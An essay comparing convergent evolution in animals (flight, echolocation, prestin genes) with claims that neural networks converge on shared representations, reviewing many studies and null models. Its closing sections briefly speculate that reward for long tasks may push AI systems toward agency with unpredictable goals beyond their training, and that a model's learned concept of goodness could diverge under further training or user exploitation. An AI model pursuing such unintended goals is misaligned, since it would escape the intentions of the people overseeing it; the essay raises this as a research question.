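Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, developed Moravec's comparison between flight and intelligence in a 2021 essay, *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He was responding to the argument that advanced AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. Kokotajlo replies that birds are all of these things too, yet people built aircraft once they had engines that were powerful enough. In his analogy, computing power corresponds to engine power.

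The history of aviation supports part of this reply, because engineers didn't need a full account of how birds fly. *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* describes a 1948 paper on a new photographic method that accurately captured a pigeon's wingbeats, which had been too fast to record. The paper appeared 45 years after the Wrights' first flight.

Aircraft therefore show that a capability can be reached without copying the animal's structure, but they don't support the expectation that similar structures will recur. Aircraft designers could measure lift, drag and thrust separately, so they could work out which parts of a bird to leave out and what they still lacked. Nobody has an equivalent equation for intelligence. The analogy makes it plausible that much of the brain's detail is unnecessary, but it can't show which parts are unnecessary or that computing power is the main thing missing.

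### How echoes limit bats and whales

An echolocating animal judges distance from the time an echo takes to return. Since the sound travels out and back,

range = speed of sound × delay ÷ 2.

A target 3 m away returns an echo after 17.5 milliseconds in air, where sound travels at about 343 m/s, and after 4 milliseconds in water, where it travels at about 1,500 m/s.

An animal that waits for each echo before calling again can call at most once per echo delay. For a target 3 m away, that allows 57 calls a second in air and 250 in water. The limit rises as the target gets closer, reaching 343 calls a second at 0.5 m in air. Bats and toothed whales both call faster as they approach prey and finish with a burst called a buzz. Bats reach nearly 200 calls a second, and porpoises make several hundred clicks a second. The shorter echo delay makes faster calling possible, and faster calling is useful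 because a nearby target can change direction relative to the hunter very quickly.

A bat's call can also drown out an echo that returns too soon, because the call can be more than 100 times louder than the echo, according to Scientific American. A call lasting 5 milliseconds overlaps with echoes from anything within 0.86 m, and most bats shorten their calls as they close in. Horseshoe bats instead make long calls at a nearly constant pitch. Their own movement slightly changes the pitch of the echo, which lets them distinguish it from the call.

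Objects much smaller than a sound's wavelength reflect little of it. Wavelength is the speed of sound divided by frequency, so a 50 kHz sound has a wavelength of about 7 mm in air but 30 mm in water. Many dolphin clicks are strongest at around 120 kHz, where the wavelength in water is about 12 mm. The width of the beam depends on diffraction, as sharpness does in a compound eye. In radians, it is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the source. At these wavelengths, a bat's mouth 1 cm wide gives a beam of about 40 degrees, and a dolphin's sound source 8 cm wide gives one of about 9 degrees. A narrow beam puts more energy on a distant target, while a wide one helps a bat keep track of an insect that dodges.

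Bats and whales also make their sounds with different organs. Most echolocating bats use the larynx and call through the mouth or nose. Toothed whales force air past structures in the nasal passages called phonic lips, and a fatty organ in the forehead, the melon, focuses the clicks. Some other mammals click with their tongues. In *Evidence for echolocation in Asian shrew moles*, Liu, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested shrew moles, small nocturnal animals that make ultrasonic clicks less than a millisecond long. They put each animal in the dark on a raised disc divided into eight sectors, with a platform below one of them. Sixteen animals of one species spent about 31% of their time in the sector above the platform, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Earplugs removed the preference, and hollow tubes that let sound through restored it. Tying the tongue stopped the clicks and removed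 the preference.

With this discovery, Liu, Hua and colleagues count at least six origins of echolocation in mammals. All six lineages measure distance in the same way, which physics explains well. They do not all use the same sound source, but they all inherited the mammalian inner ear.

### The match in prestin

Part of that inheritance is prestin, a protein in the outer hair cells of the inner ear. Prestin changes length when the voltage across the cell changes. This makes the cell lengthen and shorten, which amplifies incoming sound. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared* summarises experiments on mice without prestin, which suggest that the protein makes hearing up to 100 times more sensitive.

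Biologists can use a protein's sequence to draw a family tree, since close relatives usually have similar sequences. A tree based on prestin wrongly groups the two main lines of echolocating bats together and leaves out the fruit bats that belong with one of them. According to Williams (2013), in *Surprising Similarities in Divergent Genomes*, two teams reported in 2010 that echolocating bats and toothed whales also shared changes in prestin, although their lineages separated about 80 million years ago.

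Echolocating mammals inherited the prestin gene from a common ancestor, but the shared changes in it evolved separately. *Molecular convergence and transgenic evidence suggest a single origin of laryngeal echolocation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviews laboratory experiments in which these changes account for much of the similarity in how prestin responds to voltage in different echolocators. This response correlates with the frequencies that mammals hear best. These findings are stronger evidence of adaptation than a similar sequence alone. Allard and Kumar suggest that there may be only a few ways for a protein to work at such extreme speeds, which would explain why two lineages evolved the same one.

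### How many matches arise by chance

Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues (2013) tested whether the rest of the genome showed the same pattern as prestin. In *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, they examined 2,326 genes in 22 mammals. For each position in each protein, they measured how well the data fitted both the accepted family tree and a false one that grouped the echolocators together. Nearly 200 genes seemed to show convergence, including several involved in hearing and vision.

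Proteins in different lineages often match by chance. Proteins are built from only 20 standard amino acids, and many positions in a protein can hold only a few of these without damaging it. Two lineages that both change at such a position will often arrive at the same amino acid, whether or not they share a way of life. To interpret a count of matches, a biologist needs a null model, a calculation of how much similarity would appear without the proposed cause.

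In *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data*, Thomas and Hahn (2015) built a null model by comparing 6,400 genes across nine mammals. For each pair of species, they counted convergent changes, in which both lineages switched to the same amino acid at the same position, and divergent changes, in which they switched to different amino acids at the same position. Pairs with more divergent changes also had more convergent ones, and this relationship accounted for 88% of the variation between pairs. The bat and the dolphin had about as many convergent changes as the relationship predicted.

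A comparison with cows makes the point concrete. Cows are related to dolphins and do not echolocate.

| | Echolocating bat and dolphin | Echolocating bat and cow |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with convergent changes | 1,372 | 1,951 |
| Of these, genes also showing positive selection in both species | 91 (6.6%) | 157 (8.0%) |
| Sensory genes with convergent changes, out of 105 | 22 | 22 |

The 22 sensory genes with convergent changes in the bat and the dolphin are 21% of the sensory genes tested. Convergent changes also occurred in 21% of all 6,400 genes, so sensory genes were no more likely than others to show them. Only 14 genes had changes unique to the two echolocators, and none of those had a known sensory role. Thomas and Hahn also cite a separate analysis in which Zou and Zhang applied the 2013 team's measure to echolocating bats and cows and found the same distribution of scores.

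These results refute the claim that echolocation caused an unusually large number of convergent changes across the genome, but they don't refute the prestin result, because a few important changes could easily go unnoticed among thousands of chance ones.

Later methods try to remove more of the background matches. Gill Bejerano's group at Stanford looked for amino acids that echolocators shared but that their closer relatives without echolocation did not. Conger (2019), in *Scientists uncover genetic similarities among species that use sound to navigate*, reports that the group tested about 4,000 sets of genes with related functions. The genes in the top-ranked set help develop the cochlear ganglion, the nerve cells that carry signals from the ear to the brain. This set had 25 convergent changes in 18 genes. Earlier echolocation studies had found only two of these changes.

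Another method pairs each echolocator with a relative that doesn't echolocate. *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis of convergent traits* (2025) paired, among others, an echolocating bat with a fruit bat and a dolphin with a sheep. Prestin and several other hearing genes ranked near the top. Allard and Kumar, who helped develop the method, report that it finds strong enrichment for hearing genes, while other methods often find only marginal enrichment. One study that excluded variable positions found an excess of muscle genes but no excess of hearing genes. Allard and Kumar also warn that publication bias probably makes shared genetic causes look more common than they are. The evidence supports convergence in prestin and probably in a modest number of other hearing genes.

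### One origin in bats or two

Even within bats, it is hard to tell from the family tree how many times echolocation evolved. All the bats in one of the two main branches echolocate with the larynx. The other branch includes some that do, such as horseshoe bats, and the Old World fruit bats, which do not use the larynx to echolocate. The ancestor of all bats may have had laryngeal echolocation, which the fruit bats then lost, or it may have evolved separately in the two branches. A third possibility is that the ancestor had a primitive form, which the fruit bats lost and the other lineages developed further separately.

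Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for matches between the dolphin and the reconstructed ancestor of all bats. They found 16 convergent and 14 divergent changes in 104 hearing genes, compared with 432 convergent and 1,101 divergent changes in other genes. At the ratio in other genes, we would expect only five or six convergent changes alongside the 14 divergent ones. Comparisons with cows and with minke whales, which do not echolocate, showed no such excess. The team's null model uses the same two kinds of change as Thomas and Hahn's, but it compares hearing genes with other genes on the same branches. The signal is statistically significant but is based on few changes.

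The team also inferred the prestin sequences of the ancestor of all bats and the ancestor of the Old World fruit bats, and bred mice with each version. The two groups heard equally well at 4, 6 and 16 kHz, but at 24 and 32 kHz, mice with the fruit-bat version needed louder sounds to produce a brainstem response. This fits a loss of high-frequency hearing in the fruit-bat lineage. But an animal can hear high frequencies well without echolocating, and the tests stopped well below the frequencies that many bats use. The team accepts that its results can't distinguish a single origin from the third possibility, a primitive ability that later developed along separate paths.

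Other evidence is mixed. Nojiri and colleagues found that embryos from the echolocating branches develop differently, and interpret this as a sign of separate origins. *A 50-million-year-old, three-dimensionally preserved bat skull supports an early origin* (Hand, Maugoust and colleagues, 2023) reports inner-ear measurements from *Vielasia*, a fossil bat from outside the group that contains all living bats. The measurements suggest that laryngeal echolocation evolved before that group diversified.

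The count of at least six origins in mammals treats bats as one case, so a second origin in bats would raise it to seven. The 100 to 1 calculation for echolocation would not change, because it requires only that the ability evolved outside human ancestry.

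## Applying the checks to trained neural networks

An artificial neural network converts an input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers, and each of its layers computes a new list from the previous one. Training adjusts the connections between layers to improve the network's outputs. The list at any layer is a representation, which is the pattern of internal activity that encodes an input in a network or a brain. People who claim that networks converge may mean that single units detect the same features, that whole sets of representations have the same arrangement, that the systems behave alike, or that they have the same goals. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

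### What is alike, and how to measure it

The best-established match is between single features. Many networks trained on photographs develop units in their early layers that respond to an edge at a particular angle, and humans and mice have nerve cells that do the same. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) connects this with a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who joined the lower layers of one vision network to the upper layers of another. The joined networks still worked well, even when one had been trained on pictures of objects and the other on pictures of places. Early layers were easier to swap than later ones.

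Two systems can behave alike while relying on different features. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape. Both will call an ordinary photograph of a cat a cat, but when a cat's outline is filled with elephant skin, these networks tend to answer "elephant" and people tend to answer "cat".

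Most of the recent debate is about how representations are arranged. Representational alignment is the measured similarity between two systems' representations of the same inputs. Three tiny networks that each represent a picture by a single number can illustrate how one common measure works.

| | Apple | Pear | Dog | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
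| Network C | 0 | 1 | 50 | 60 |

Each picture's nearest neighbour is the picture with the closest number. In A, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf, while in B it is the pear. The other three pictures have the same nearest neighbours in A and B, so the alignment between A and B is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A and C match on all four pictures and score 1, even though C puts the dog and the wolf ten times as far apart as A does. The measure ignores distances as long as the neighbours are the same. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.33 by chance, because each picture has only three possible neighbours.

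Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. They scored each pair of networks by the fraction of the ten nearest neighbours that a picture and its caption had in common. The highest score was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten on average, while chance would produce about 0.01. They leave open whether that is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

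### What could take the place of light and air

An argument from eyes or wings to neural networks needs a substitute for the constraints of light and air, which do not act on a network's internals. Researchers have proposed the statistics of the data, the demands of the task and the pressure to compress.

The platonic representation hypothesis, the boldest version of this idea, holds that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one, and networks tend toward simple solutions. As evidence, they compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

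They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Take a network that learns to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to two things a and b approaches

similarity = log[P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant.

If apples and pears occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 4, or about 1.4. Suppose that every event leaves exactly one picture and one sentence. Then the probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so a network trained on either should learn the same similarities. This prediction follows from a stated constraint, as the second check requires. But real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

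Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose that the shared constraint is compression under changing conditions. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them uses a compact rule, but the rule needs a new exception for every cow on a beach. A rule based on the cow itself is less compact at first but keeps working when the background changes. Dittrich and Kinne also consider that brains and networks may be alike only because they share data, tasks and some design features. To test between the two explanations, they suggest keeping the data and architecture fixed while varying how conditions change during training. Prediction may have a similar effect to compression. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that it can push networks that model the same environment towards a shared structure, within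 limits set by their architecture.

Two studies from 2025 looked for convergence between networks and brains. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The vision models received the photographs and the language models received captions. Models that did better on standard tests tended to be more like the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Test performance therefore accounts for about 79% of the variation in brain alignment among the language models but only 28% among the vision models, based on the squared correlations.

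Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. In the language models, brain alignment levelled off after about a tenth of training, when scores on two language tests were only about halfway to their maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that models may need to develop brain-like representations before they can perform well. The order of events can't establish that, since nobody stopped a model from becoming brain-like and checked whether it improved anyway.

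In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied the possible causes of convergence separately. They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabelled pictures, and tested how well each network's activity could predict the brain activity of people looking at the same photographs. For the largest version, the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after, and the correlation at the best location in the brain reached 0.45. Size mattered only slightly, as a network with 1.1 billion adjustable connections scored 0.107 and one with 21 million scored 0.096.

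They then trained three networks of identical design on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. Training made all three more brain-like, but the network trained on photographs was the most brain-like, both in early visual areas and in the prefrontal cortex. The other two converged partially with early visual areas. Because only the type of image differed, this is more direct evidence of a constraint than a correlation across hundreds of models that differ in many ways. However, the experiment covers only one family of networks.

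### One reality or overlapping worlds

Bosch and colleagues accept that many networks align with brains but doubt that a single best model of reality is the reason. They borrow the term *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on and that matters to it. A bee's umwelt includes ultraviolet light but not red. Under the umwelt representation hypothesis, systems align only where their constraints overlap, including their senses, goals and energy supply as well as their surroundings.

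Humans take the photographs used in these studies, name the categories and design the network architectures, sometimes by imitating the visual system. The studies may therefore have found one cluster of human-like systems. The platonic hypothesis implies that the remaining differences should shrink as networks improve, but Bosch and colleagues expect some differences to persist because they suit different needs. They argue that more brain capacity and more data would not give a bee human representations.

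The satellite and cell results fit the umwelt hypothesis well, but they don't prove it. Those networks were trained on 10 million images and the main DINOv3 networks on 1.7 billion, so the gap might narrow with more training. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because its supporters can attribute almost any mismatch to some difference in constraints. It becomes testable when someone names the important constraint before measuring the alignment.

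The convergent abstraction hypothesis, from May 2026, makes a similar claim about concepts. An abstraction is a compressed summary. A few variables, such as position and speed, can often stand in for the roughly 10^25 needed to describe every atom in an apple. According to the hypothesis, systems that have to compress similar surroundings for similar purposes should form similar abstractions.

The similarity between image classifiers and people can be fragile. Classifiers label ordinary pictures of apples as people do. But an adversarial change, a tiny alteration chosen to mislead the network, can make a classifier confidently label an apple a toaster when people barely notice the difference. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same picture. These classifiers were much harder to mislead, and the changes that still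 worked made sense to people. For instance, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The more human-like concept depended on a design choice as well as on the pictures.

When a concept recurs across learners, the recurrence must have a cause, but that cause may be in the world or in something the learners have in common. Wings recur because of the physics of flight, and the lift equation identifies that cause without reference to any animal. Most concepts have no counterpart to the lift equation, so the example of wings doesn't show that concepts that recur must also reflect something in the world.

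### How separate the models are

Two networks that start with different random connections are separate trials of training, but not of anything they share from the start. Many networks share architectures, published methods and sources of data. When Shen and colleagues grouped models by their patterns of brain alignment, the models divided mainly by architecture, and many language models also clustered by family. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preference for human-like systems and the available hardware may have contributed to convergence.

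Human writing is another shared source. Most of the people who wrote the text used to train language models could see, so agreement between a language model and a vision model may not be independent evidence. Huh and colleagues found that colours have similar arrangements in language models and in a representation built from the colours that occur together in photographs, and that both roughly match human perception. But both the text and the photographs depend on the human eye, because people with human colour vision wrote the text and ordinary cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes.

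Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, looks for convergence in network designs. Spiro lists 14 design features that different research groups invented three to five times. One is attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. Attention still has four origins under a stricter rule that requires different fields of application and no shared authors. But Spiro concedes that researchers, unlike biological lineages, read one another's work, and treats the counts as upper bounds. Having no shared authors is weak evidence of separate invention when the authors attend the same conferences. The counts also concern what engineers chose to build, so they can't show what networks learn.

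Spiro also describes a study in which three language models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77. The models over- or underestimated topics similar to those that people had misjudged before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that these biases came from human text. Agreement among such models is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters.

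### What survives a null model

Alignment scores can also rise for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first is network width, which affects scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure Shen and colleagues used. CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Even for unrelated networks, it grows roughly with the number of units in a layer divided by the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike. The second is comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and keeping the best match, which gives 144 chances of a high score by chance for two 12-layer networks and 1,600 for two 40-layer networks.

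Gröger and colleagues built a null model by shuffling which caption went with which picture and then repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. Many shuffles give a threshold that unrelated pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1,

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold),

and anything below the threshold counts as zero. A raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.37 if the threshold is 0.05, but only 0.14 if the threshold is 0.3.

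They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The nearest-neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed at about 0.85. The CKA result suggests that model size could also explain part of the brain correlation Shen and colleagues reported, since their language models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Recalculating that correlation with shuffled pairings would show how much of it comes from model size.

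In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked whether only local agreement survives calibration. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 inputs, then counted how many links two networks shared. This agreement about the overall layout also survived calibration in all 204 pairs. They then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's credit to about 0.39, the average score fell to 35% of its original value. At a setting ten times as strict, it fell to 5.5%. Scores for nearest neighbours fell similarly. Stricter scoring was bound to lower the scores, but it also weakened the tendency of more capable models to align better.

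Vision and language networks agree less on nearest neighbours when the set of pictures is larger. With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may choose the same neighbour for a car because the set contains few other vehicles. With millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the set to 15 million, and the vision-language agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so agreement is possible in a set that large. Vision-language agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. The two types of network share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Longer captions helped only up to about 100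 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions is not the whole explanation.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. When the researchers measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, recent models did not continue the 2024 trend. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain language prediction.

Shuffling rules out chance but not common ancestry. It shows how alike two networks would look if their inputs were unrelated. Agreement beyond that level is real, but it could still come from shared human data. The genome studies of bats and dolphins also had cows as a control. A similar control for AI would be a network that shares the usual data and architecture but lacks the proposed pressure.

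### Three claims compared

The checks give very different results for edge detectors, everyday object concepts, and goals or moral concepts.

| Check | Edge detectors | Everyday object concepts | Goals and moral concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is alike? | Units that respond to edges at particular angles | Broad categories, but not fine distinctions | Mainly words and behaviour |
| Which constraint? | Economical coding of natural images | Which things occur together, and which categories people use | Rewards for completing tasks may favour goal-seeking, but not particular values |
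| How independent? | Fairly: training produces the detectors | Weakly: shared photographs, labels and text | Very weakly: models learn moral language from people |
| Same conditions? | Yes, for networks that learn from natural images | Often for ordinary inputs, less so under adversarial changes | Largely unknown |

Edge detectors do best on these checks because the constraint predicts them. Bosch and colleagues describe them as the optimal way to break down natural images when energy is limited. Humans and mice probably inherited theirs from a common ancestor, so they count as one origin, but networks develop their own in training. The constraint still gives no reason to expect edge detectors in a network that never receives images.

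Among goals, the case for convergence is strongest for agency, the flexible pursuit of some goal. Many animal lineages pursue goals flexibly, and developers reward AI systems for completing long tasks. A system that tries another route when it meets an obstacle will earn more reward than one that gives up. Many different goals also share intermediate steps, such as gathering information. We can therefore identify a pressure towards agency in advance, and it does act on some AI systems. But we can't predict from it which goals they will pursue, or whether they will pursue them outside the tasks they trained on.

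Convergence in perception is weak evidence that motives will also converge. Almost any system benefits from representing its surroundings accurately, but different systems don't all benefit from having the same motives. For example, a bat and the moth it hunts both benefit from knowing where the other is, but the bat needs to catch the moth and the moth needs to escape.

Moral concepts add a further difficulty. A common explanation of human moral instincts is that they evolved because our ancestors lived and cooperated in large groups of mostly unrelated people. Language models did not evolve under that pressure, but they learn from text written by people whose ancestors did. They may therefore learn the human concept of goodness without the motives that usually accompany it, just as a person can understand selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or altruistic.

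Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, learned a general concept of goodness. If that concept is like the classifiers' concept of an apple, it could match the human one in ordinary cases but diverge from it under further training or when a determined user exploits the differences. To test this, researchers could look for cases where the two concepts lead to different judgments, and measure what the model does as well as what it calls good.
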